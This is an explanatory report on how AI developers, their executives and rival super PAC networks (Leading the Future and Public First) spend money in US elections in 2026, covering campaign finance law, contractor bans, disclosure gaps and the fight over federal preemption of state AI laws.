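# AI developers, campaign money and AI safety PACs in US politics

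## How can AI companies and their staff take part in US politics?

AI companies take part in American politics in much the same ways as banks or drug makers. Their executives, employees and investors give to candidates, and the companies finance political groups and lobby Congress and federal agencies. The scale of this activity grew before the midterm elections of November 2026. A former Facebook policy official told the public broadcaster NPR, in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), that Silicon Valley's money in earlier campaigns came mainly from executives' personal gifts and employee-funded committees. By mid-July 2026, groups that may spend without limit had put $43.3 million of AI-related money into congressional races. Two networks dominate this spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook for AI, while Public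 First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic.

The rules depend on whose money it is and who decides how to spend it. A company's president may legally make a contribution that the company itself cannot, and a donor may give an outside group that backs a candidate hundreds of times the limit for the candidate's own campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), a six-member agency, administers the campaign rules. The dollar limits below come from its chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

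| Channel | Whose money | Limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal gift to a candidate | The donor's own | $3,500 per election | The donor's name, once gifts exceed $200 |
| Employee-funded corporate PAC | Voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year per person | Usually $5,000 per candidate per election | Donors above $200, and every gift to a candidate |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, other groups | None, but no gifts to candidates | Donors above $200, and spending |
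| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Individuals, companies, unions, other groups | None on gifts it receives; only some of its work may be electoral | Its election spending, but generally not its donors |
| Registered lobbying | The company's own | None | Quarterly spending and the issues lobbied on |

### Gifts with a cap

An engineer at an AI company may give to candidates on the same terms as anyone else. One person can normally give a candidate up to $7,000, made up of $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. The Supreme Court struck down the overall limit on a donor's contributions to candidates in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), so a donor may give that much to as many candidates as they like. Foreign nationals, including staff on work visas, may not give at all.

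These gifts still add up when enough colleagues make them. Citation Needed's *Elections*, an online tracker, counts $231,300 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats. A total like Sullivan's takes at least a couple of dozen givers. Lobbyists sometimes collect the gifts, which is called bundling. A campaign must name any lobbyist it credits with raising more than $23,300, according to Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026*.

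The "companies" in such a count are their political action committees (PACs), because a corporation may not give its own money to a federal candidate. It may set up a PAC and pay the running costs, but the money the PAC gives out must come from people. According to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* (short for "separate segregated fund", the legal name for a corporate PAC), the company may ask only a restricted class of people associated with it to contribute, and may not reimburse them or pay them a bonus to cover the gift.

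### Unlimited independent spending

Two court decisions in 2010 greatly expanded how companies can spend money on elections. *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes them as arguably the most fundamental change to campaign finance law in decades. Courts allow limits on campaign money only to prevent corruption. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that spending does not pose this risk if the spender acts independently of the candidate. Companies and unions may therefore use their own treasury funds to pay for independent ads that call for a candidate's election or defeat, which are known as independent expenditures.

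Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress may not cap gifts to groups that only spend independently. It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can the gifts that fund it. The ruling led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Supporters see this as free speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* records that opponents see it as a way around the spirit of the contribution limits.

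A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit. It may lobby, run issue campaigns, do some election work and give to super PACs, and it generally does not have to name its donors. If it buys ads for or against a candidate, it must report the purchase to the FEC, but it has to identify only the donors who earmarked money for that purpose. Nonprofits and shell companies that hid their donors spent at least $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal elections, nearly double the 2020 figure, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry, 2026), an analysis for the Brennan Center, which favors stricter disclosure. Donors can still choose to disclose their gifts, as Anthropic did when it announced that it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, which did not have to disclose the gift.

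### What coordination means

Super PACs and corporations may spend without limit only if they act independently of campaigns. If either coordinates an ad with a campaign, the cost legally counts as a contribution to the candidate, which neither may make.

Under the test in FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an ad counts as coordinated only if someone other than the campaign pays for it, its content is electoral, and the payer and the campaign have had certain kinds of contact. Content is electoral if, for instance, the ad urges a vote for someone, or names a House candidate and runs in that candidate's district within 90 days of the election. Contact is usually the disputed part, and it doesn't require a formal agreement. It covers ads that the campaign requested or approved, ads whose message, audience or timing the campaign helped to choose, and ads that followed a substantial discussion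 of the campaign's plans or needs. An ad can also meet the contact condition if a consultant who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days passes on inside information.

The exceptions are broad. A candidate may answer an outside group's questions about policy, as long as the two don't discuss the campaign's plans or needs, and the group may use anything the campaign has published. A super PAC can therefore ask a candidate about AI regulation, use the answer to decide whether to spend, and then look up the campaign's preferred themes on its website. Petry notes that both leading Democrats in the 2026 Texas Senate primary reportedly posted strategies on their websites that friendly super PACs could follow. In 2024 the FEC issued an opinion that also lets candidates coordinate door-to-door canvassing with outside groups. The Campaign Legal Center's *Updates and News* calls that opinion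 "legally indefensible".

Political parties now have more freedom than outside groups to coordinate spending with candidates. On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The vote was 6–3, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The FEC's summary, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), says the majority reasoned that Congress may target only corruption in which money is traded for official acts, and that contribution limits, earmarking rules and disclosure already guard against donors using a party to pass money to candidates.

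The ruling has a modest practical effect on AI donors. The law firm Covington notes in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) that the ruling does not change the limits on giving by individuals and corporate PACs, or companies' freedom to give to outside groups. An executive may still give only $44,300 a year to the main account of each national party committee. But the party can now spend that money on ads it plans with the candidate, which a super PAC cannot do however much money it has.

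### Companies that sell to the government

AI developers that seek or hold federal contracts face a stricter rule than other companies. Federal contractors may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs in federal elections, or make the independent expenditures that *Citizens United* allows other companies to make. The ban begins when negotiations start or when the agency sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or the talks end, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* (2024).

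The ban on political contributions by federal contractors has large gaps. A contractor's officers, employees and shareholders may give their own money, so Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, can help finance Leading the Future whatever contracts OpenAI holds. Petry describes Think Big, a super PAC in that network, as "funded by OpenAI", whereas NPR names Brockman personally, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The difference matters because the ban applies to gifts from a contractor but not to personal gifts from its president. A contractor may also keep an employee-funded PAC. The ban does not cover state or local elections, and it applies only to firms that contract directly with a federal agency, so a developer that sells through another company would seem to be exempt.

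The law is less clear on gifts to nonprofits. The ban extends to payments "to any person for any political purpose or use", which could include money that a 501(c)(4) will spend on federal elections. It probably doesn't cover money for the same nonprofit's policy research. A general gift that might pay for either is harder to classify, so a cautious company would ordinarily ask the FEC for an advisory opinion.

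Enforcement of the ban on contractor donations has been light. The first known penalty for a contractor's donation to a super PAC came in 2017, when the FEC fined a construction firm $34,000 for giving $200,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*. Courts have upheld the ban, but the commission does not search campaign reports for violations, the Campaign Legal Center says.

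### A commission without a quorum

The FEC could not issue advisory opinions or punish anyone throughout the 2026 campaign because it lacked the four members it needs to do either. It lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, after President Trump dismissed one commissioner and two others left, and a later resignation reduced it to two members. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counted a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. When the article appeared on December 7, 2026, the Senate was about to vote on two Republican nominees who would restore the quorum, and Greenwood thought they would probably be confirmed.

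The staff kept processing and publishing campaign reports throughout, and kept flagging missing data and excessive gifts. So the public record of who gave to which super PAC in 2026 is about as good as in any other year, but nobody had the power to investigate suspicious entries.

### One million dollars by three routes

Suppose a super PAC is running ads in a House primary and receives $1 million.

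If an AI executive donates to a super PAC, the PAC's next report lists the executive's name and employer, along with the date and amount of the donation. Anyone who reads the report can connect the PAC's ads to the AI industry, though the names of the networks' committees, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and American Mission, may not reveal the link.

If a company gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit for its general work, and the nonprofit later gives $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's disclosure report names only the nonprofit. Voters will learn of the company's part only if the company or the nonprofit chooses to tell them. This is legal if the nonprofit made its own decision to give, but not if the company told it to pass the money along, because federal law forbids giving in another person's name.

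In the last version, someone sets up a corporation in the spring, puts $1 million into it, and has it give the money to the super PAC in the summer. The super PAC's report shows the corporation's name, which may mean nothing to anybody. The gift can be legal if the corporation is a young firm with real income, but not if it is a shell that exists to hide the true donor. Because the entry in the report looks the same in both cases, telling them apart requires an investigation, which the FEC could not open in 2026.

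A super PAC that raises its money late enough can hide its donors, including the executive, until after the election. Spenders must report independent expenditures of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and those of $1,000 or more within 24 hours just before an election, but donors' names appear only in periodic reports. Petry gives the example of Kentucky 4th PAC, which appeared in the last weeks of a 2026 House primary, spent $6.5 million, and did not have to name its donors until afterward.

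### Lobbying, and the question of preemption

Lobbying follows separate rules. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies register their lobbyists and report every quarter how much they spent and on which issues, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Spending is not capped, and federal contractors may lobby too. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million and OpenAI $1.02 million, according to the reform group Issue One.

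Much of the lobbying and most of the campaign money concern whether Congress should preempt state AI laws, meaning override them with a federal law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can, within its powers, set a minimum that states may exceed, or forbid states to regulate a subject at all, even if it sets no federal rule in their place. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. A sufficiently broad preemption law would void those requirements, and nothing would replace them unless Congress wrote a replacement into the bill.

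Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state rules slows innovation and confuses companies that operate in several states, the Texas Tribune reports. Defenders of state laws answer that states can act faster than a gridlocked Congress and tailor rules to local needs. In 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Leading the Future also wants one national framework. Public First Action wants states to keep their authority. When Anthropic announced its gift to the group, it described the group's position more narrowly, as opposition to freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Under that description, the group might accept preemption if the federal law were strong enough.

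## What is Leading the Future, and what does the industry's money want?

Leading the Future is a network of political groups that spends the AI industry's money to elect the industry's allies to Congress. Its organizers registered the central super PAC with the FEC on August 15, 2025. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the group had amassed $100 million by the end of that month, though much of it turned out to be promises. Two consultants run the network. Josh Vlasto is a Democrat who worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when he was governor of New York. Zac Moffatt is a Republican digital strategist who worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, as Fortune (2025) reported at the launch, and the network borrows its methods from Fairshake.

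### One fund, two parties and a nonprofit

The central super PAC collects most of the money but buys no election ads. It sends money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. According to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, Think Big had spent $19.7 million for and against candidates by November 11, 2026, and American Mission had spent $16.3 million. A state committee, American Mission Florida, also supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

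The network's separate arms let it tailor its ads to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad described Chris Gober, a Texas Republican backed by American Mission, as a "MAGA warrior".

The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that runs ads about legislation rather than elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its purpose at launch as winning federal rather than state regulation. NOTUS explains that such a group may even praise or criticize a candidate by name. If it avoids phrases like "vote for" and "defeat", it must publicly disclose little more than the total it raised each year.

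Some of its work has been less open than advertising. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that it was paying social media influencers to spread warnings about Chinese AI. In June 2026 Build American AI admitted that a vendor it had hired had run anonymous fake accounts on X, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

### Who pays, and how much

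Nearly all the money in the network's federal filings comes from four people.

| Donor | Who they are | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | $50 million, half from each | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI's president and his wife | $25 million, half from each | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway | Venture capitalist | $500,000 | Think Big |
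| Joe Lonsdale | Co-founder of the data company Palantir, through a firm of his | $250,000 | American Mission |
| Perplexity | AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future |

News reports put the network's fundraising at $75 million, $125 million or $140 million. All three figures can be right because they count different things.

The central super PAC alone had received $75 million by the end of March 2026. NOTUS found $50.3 million in the PAC's filing for 2025. The PAC received another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the network, uses the $75 million total when it says that the Brockmans gave about a third of the money.

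The $125 million is the network's own figure for the second half of 2025, and it covers the affiliated super PACs and nonprofits too. Federal filings account for only about $51 million of it. The rest must have gone to groups outside the FEC's reporting system or consist of pledges that donors had not yet paid.

The $140 million that the network announced in April 2026 is the same kind of total, and it appears to include pledges. The network's total rose by about $15 million in a quarter when the central super PAC alone took in $25 million, so the earlier total had probably already counted some of that money. The difference between pledges and money received matters because a pledge can fall through. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, and by the fall of 2026 they had given half.

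The Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the FEC (2026) probably doesn't confirm the $125 million from public records, though it seems to. It lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, which together with the Brockmans' gifts makes $125 million. But the super PAC had received only $75 million at the time, so the list appears to count the founders' money twice. The $180 million in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic's gifts to the other side.

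### The Fairshake model

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, showed in 2024 that a single industry could frighten Congress without persuading the public. Its backers, including Andreessen Horowitz, first built a reserve far larger than any one race required. They used some of it to support friendly candidates in both parties and some to attack a few opponents. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her 2024 Senate race in California, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto skeptic.

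The attacks are meant to influence the politicians who see them. A House candidate who persuades a hundred people to give the legal maximum raises $700,000. If an industry group can respond with $10 million, a legislator with no strong feelings about crypto has good reason to avoid the subject. The money deters legislators even when it isn't spent, as long as they know it is available. Soon afterward, Congress passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar) that the industry wanted. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) attributes that law to Fairshake's spending, which it puts at $200 million, but the crypto industry also gained a friendly president in the same election, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

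Leading the Future's network has spent $27.9 million supporting 50 candidates, an average of about $558,000 each, according to PaidForPolitics. It spent $8.2 million opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law. The network's central super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

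It's less clear that crypto's strategy should work for AI. Most voters in 2024 had no opinion about crypto regulation, so accepting Fairshake's help did candidates little harm. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the rival Public First network, told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI and that the industry could not count on "a complacent public". Carson is an opponent, but his point is a good one. If voters dislike a donor, its support hurts the candidates it backs and its attacks make their rivals look better. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them. A rival super PAC commissioned that poll, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote, so the exact share deserves little weight.

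### The case for one national rulebook

The network argues that differing state AI laws hurt startups more than large companies. A developer that puts a model online offers it in every state at once, so it must either follow each state's rules or build to the strictest of them. Andreessen Horowitz has long warned of a "patchwork of state laws". The cost of complying with one is largely fixed, because a lawyer who reads fifty statutes charges a startup with ten employees about what the same work would cost Google. That bill is trivial for Google but could put the startup out of business. On this view, rules meant to restrain big companies end up protecting them from competition.

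The second part of the case is that if regulation delays American models, Chinese developers will catch up and the United States will lose an economic and military advantage. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said at the launch that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI". Moffatt and Vlasto have warned lawmakers against "demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind".

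Moffatt and Vlasto say they want a single federal law as the remedy, a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities". That description doesn't specify what companies would have to do. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. The suspicion is understandable, since the network spent $10 million in 2025 on a campaign for federal preemption.

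Vlasto rejects that reading. He told CNBC that Leading the Future does not oppose state laws, and he pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. The network endorsed the act only in its final form, after Governor Kathy Hochul had won changes that weakened the reporting requirements and reduced the penalties. It continued to oppose Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. Build American AI also supported an Illinois safety bill in May 2026, but Gizmodo reports that it criticized the bill's requirement for outside audits of frontier models, arguing that bureaucracies without enough expertise might politicize the audits.

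The network has moved from wanting states to stay out toward accepting state laws with similar, moderate requirements. This is more consistent with its objection to a patchwork of state laws than it looks, because there isn't much of a patchwork if New York, California and Illinois all require roughly the same of a developer.

The argument about startups is harder to reconcile with the laws in dispute. The RAISE Act and its California counterpart put their main duties on the largest developers, not on ten-person companies. The argument is stronger against state laws that cover every business that uses AI, for instance to screen job applicants. It is also awkward for these donors because, although Andreessen Horowitz invests in many startups, the network's other main backer is the president of one of the biggest established AI companies.

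### OpenAI and its president

OpenAI says it has nothing to do with the network. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), the company said it had given no money to any super PAC or candidate and had no employee-funded PAC. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

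The evidence supports OpenAI's position that it has not funded Leading the Future. Federal filings list the Brockmans as donors, not the company, and Leading the Future's spokesman told Transformer that no part of the network had ever received OpenAI funds. The Campaign Legal Center's September report lists OpenAI among AI donors, but this conflicts with the donor records cited in the group's own complaint, which name only Brockman and his wife.

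Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on the creation of the super PACs and Build American AI. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help run the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. OpenAI says Lehane gave advice at the start and has no current involvement.

In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that four entities were funding the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Both accounts could be honest, because the Brockmans fund Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, and Leamer might well have shortened "OpenAI's president" to "OpenAI".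 Even so, his remarks suggest that people inside the network thought of OpenAI as a backer whose wishes mattered.

### Industry money outside the network

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds its own political committees with company money. They focus on state legislatures, where most American AI law has been written so far. In August and September 2025, Meta announced a California committee and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project. It later added Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Meta's aims overlap with Leading the Future's, but Meta controls its own money, and its donations clearly represent the company.

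Alliance for a Better Future is a smaller conservative group that supports Republicans. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes it as pro-AI and allied with Leading the Future. The alliance spent about $2 million supporting three Senate candidates, Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost.

Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) allied with the White House and backed by Trump adviser David Sacks, planned to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose. Leading the Future, by contrast, also helps Democrats, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that its launch had annoyed the White House.

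Older technology companies still give in the traditional way, through employee-funded PACs. The PACs of Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave campaigns about $2.3 million in total, less than Leading the Future's network spent on Bores alone.

### The Delaware companies

The public can see who funds Think Big and American Mission but can't easily see whom they pay. The Intercept found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants.

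The Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC about both companies in May, by which time the two super PACs had sent more than 90 percent of their spending through them. It found that the companies had been registered on the same day, October 30, 2025, and that both gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and Summit's only other known client was American Mission Florida, which belongs to the same network. Yet each company had supposedly supplied a full range of campaign services, in Summit's case from television ads and text messages to banking fees.

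Federal law requires a super PAC to name the businesses it pays. If it hires a real advertising agency, it ordinarily doesn't have to name the agency's subcontractors. The complaint therefore depends on whether Summit and Lantern are real agencies. The Campaign Legal Center argues that they are extensions of the super PACs. If so, the super PACs would have to disclose the firms that did the work. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the group, suggested to The Intercept that some vendors may not want the public to know they took the job.

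Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions, though it had earlier told Wired that its practices were legal. The circumstances are suspicious, but they don't prove a violation. The FEC could have settled the matter by demanding the companies' records, but it lacked a quorum.

### Second thoughts

The Brockmans never gave their second $25 million, which was due in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that there were no plans to give more, and apologized that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the New York Times obtained the message. OpenAI employees had criticized the original gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

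The super PACs grew cautious too. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had misjudged how much people disliked data centers and feared for their jobs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly conceded that the AI industry's political spending was not working (Charles, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*). He said this in an early October interview with Politico, in which he also acknowledged a remaining gap with Anthropic over regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

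## What are the AI safety PACs, and who pays for them?

AI safety PACs are political committees whose stated aim is to elect candidates who favor binding safeguards on advanced AI. The largest belong to Public First, a network founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah. They announced it in November 2025 as a counterweight to Leading the Future. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes Stewart as saying then that the question was whether the country would have "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created".

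Four smaller groups also spent on the pro-regulation side in 2026. Dream NYC and You Can Push Back are close to Public First. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together aim instead to make the AI industry's support a liability for politicians who accept it.

### One nonprofit and three super PACs

Most of the network's money passes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that funds Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. Carson leads the Democratic PAC and Stewart the Republican one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. A third super PAC, Public First, passes donations from individuals to the other two. It had not bought any election ads itself by December 2, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

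| Super PAC | Raised by September 30, 2026 | Of which from Public First Action | Spent for or against candidates by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | None |
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $7.9 million |

The "raised" column counts about $4.3 million twice, because Public First transferred that much to the other two super PACs. Without the double counting, the three took in about $29.7 million. Public First Action supplied $24.3 million of that, or roughly four fifths.

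In Leading the Future's network, the super PAC gives money to the nonprofit rather than the reverse, which makes the network's election money easier to trace.

### What Anthropic gave, and why

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on February 12, it said that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations opposed to AI safeguards and that few organized efforts existed on the other side. It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Critics suspect the company of wanting rules that suit its business. Anthropic answered that good policy would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

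On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. This time it pointed to its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organizations, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. It now wanted governments to be able to check developers' safety claims, fine developers that break the rules, and slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

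Anthropic is the network's biggest known donor, but it probably hasn't supplied most of the money. Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first gift by then (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so about three quarters of the total had come from other donors. Adding the July gift would bring Anthropic's share to about 40 percent. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, which would be right only if much of the $80 million was unpaid pledges. That is possible, because Leading the Future's totals also seem to include pledges.

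### The staff and the unnamed donors

Anthropic's employees have also given their own money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. Unlike the company's gifts, his money can pay for campaigns for or against particular politicians, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists five more Anthropic employees, who together gave $2.15 million in the same quarter, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike, a leader of the company's alignment research. Nearly all the rest of that quarter's money came from a Google DeepMind engineer.

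Amodei's gift is legally the same kind as Greg Brockman's to Leading the Future, though Brockman and his wife have given 25 times as much. The staff gave the three Public First super PACs about $3.4 million in total, a little over a tenth of what those committees raised. Employees also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic* counts $263,000 to Alex Bores, $202,000 to Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote AI safety legislation, and $192,000 to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for a House seat in Colorado.

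Nobody outside the network knows who gave the $24.3 million that reached the super PACs through the nonprofit. At least $5.5 million had reached them this way by April 2026, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called the arrangement a "dark money" vehicle. It found that no other AI nonprofit was then sending money to super PACs, and noted that Public First Action's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI issues. The nonprofit declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that keeping some donors anonymous "seems pretty standard".

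Cohen is right that the practice is common in Washington, and secrecy about a dangerous AI model could do a different kind of harm from secrecy about a donor. Still, voters could find out who was paying for a Think Big ad but not who was paying for a Jobs and Democracy ad. Carson told CNBC in July that the donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, without naming anyone.

### The bar on election use

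Anthropic's donation was not supposed to pay for election ads. The company's February announcement did not mention this condition. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money to back candidates, and other news outlets assumed the same. The condition became public in April, when Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections".

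For two months, neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the reports. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argued that the mistake probably helped the network, because donors and politicians believed that a very rich company was backing its ads and that millions more would follow.

Anthropic wrote in July that neither gift may go toward electing or defeating candidates at any level of government, including state and local. This is broader than the condition its spokesperson had described, and broader than the contractor ban requires, since the ban applies only to federal elections. It isn't clear whether the February gift had always carried the broader condition or whether the spokesperson mentioned only the part that Transformer had asked about. A spokesman on the Public First side agreed with Anthropic on the main point, telling CNBC that the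 first gift was for educating the public.

A gift restricted to other uses can still free up money for elections, though. Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from donors who set no conditions, and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can keep its promise to the company by spending that $20 million on education, and still increase its election budget by moving some of the other donors' money out of education.

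Under tax law, a 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which is usually read to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. In the example, the company's gift has raised the budget from $60 million to $80 million. The limit on election spending has therefore risen by about $10 million, from just under $30 million to just under $40 million, even though none of the company's own money went to elections.

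Public First Action's finances look much like the example. By its own count, it had more than $60 million from donors other than Anthropic at the end of June, and it had given $24.3 million to its super PACs by the end of September. If most of those donors let it spend their money on elections, Anthropic's restriction probably didn't reduce the network's election spending. Transformer had warned in April that without Anthropic's money the network might prove "a paper tiger". The network's super PACs had spent $3.48 million by then and about $26 million by early December, compared with about $36 million for Think Big and American Mission.

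The bar helps Anthropic avoid breaking the contractor ban, and it means that the company's own funds should not have paid for any ad urging a vote for a candidate. It also means that the money for those ads had to come from other people, most of whom the public can't identify.

Education and electioneering can also be hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an ad that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the ad may not count as political activity under the tax rules because it didn't tell anyone how to vote. Whether Anthropic's money could pay for an ad like that depends on how strictly Anthropic and Public First Action read the word "influence".

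### What the network wants from candidates

In its February announcement, Anthropic listed the priorities it shared with Public First Action: public information about how frontier developers manage risks, export controls on AI chips, targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a strong federal framework that does not preempt state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

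Carson has confirmed that the opposition to preemption is conditional. If Washington produced a comprehensive approach, he told CNBC, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Leading the Future also wants a national law, so the two networks disagree mainly about how much that law must require of developers before it overrides state laws.

To sort candidates, the network sends a questionnaire to people running for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. It covers transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblower protection and the roles of federal and state governments, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The topics are broad enough for a candidate in either party to find something to agree with. Anthropic called in July for a power to block a model's release, but the topics don't commit anyone to supporting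 that power.

Some of the choices are hard to explain by policy alone. Public First Action's first ad praised two bills by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who was running for governor of Tennessee. Blackburn had opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws, but one of the bills would codify President Trump's call for a national framework, made in an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Jenkins notes that Public First ran ads for Byron Donalds in Florida, citing his apparent opposition to preempting state AI laws. Leading the Future backed Donalds too. At least one of the networks must have misjudged him, or each was buying goodwill from a likely governor.

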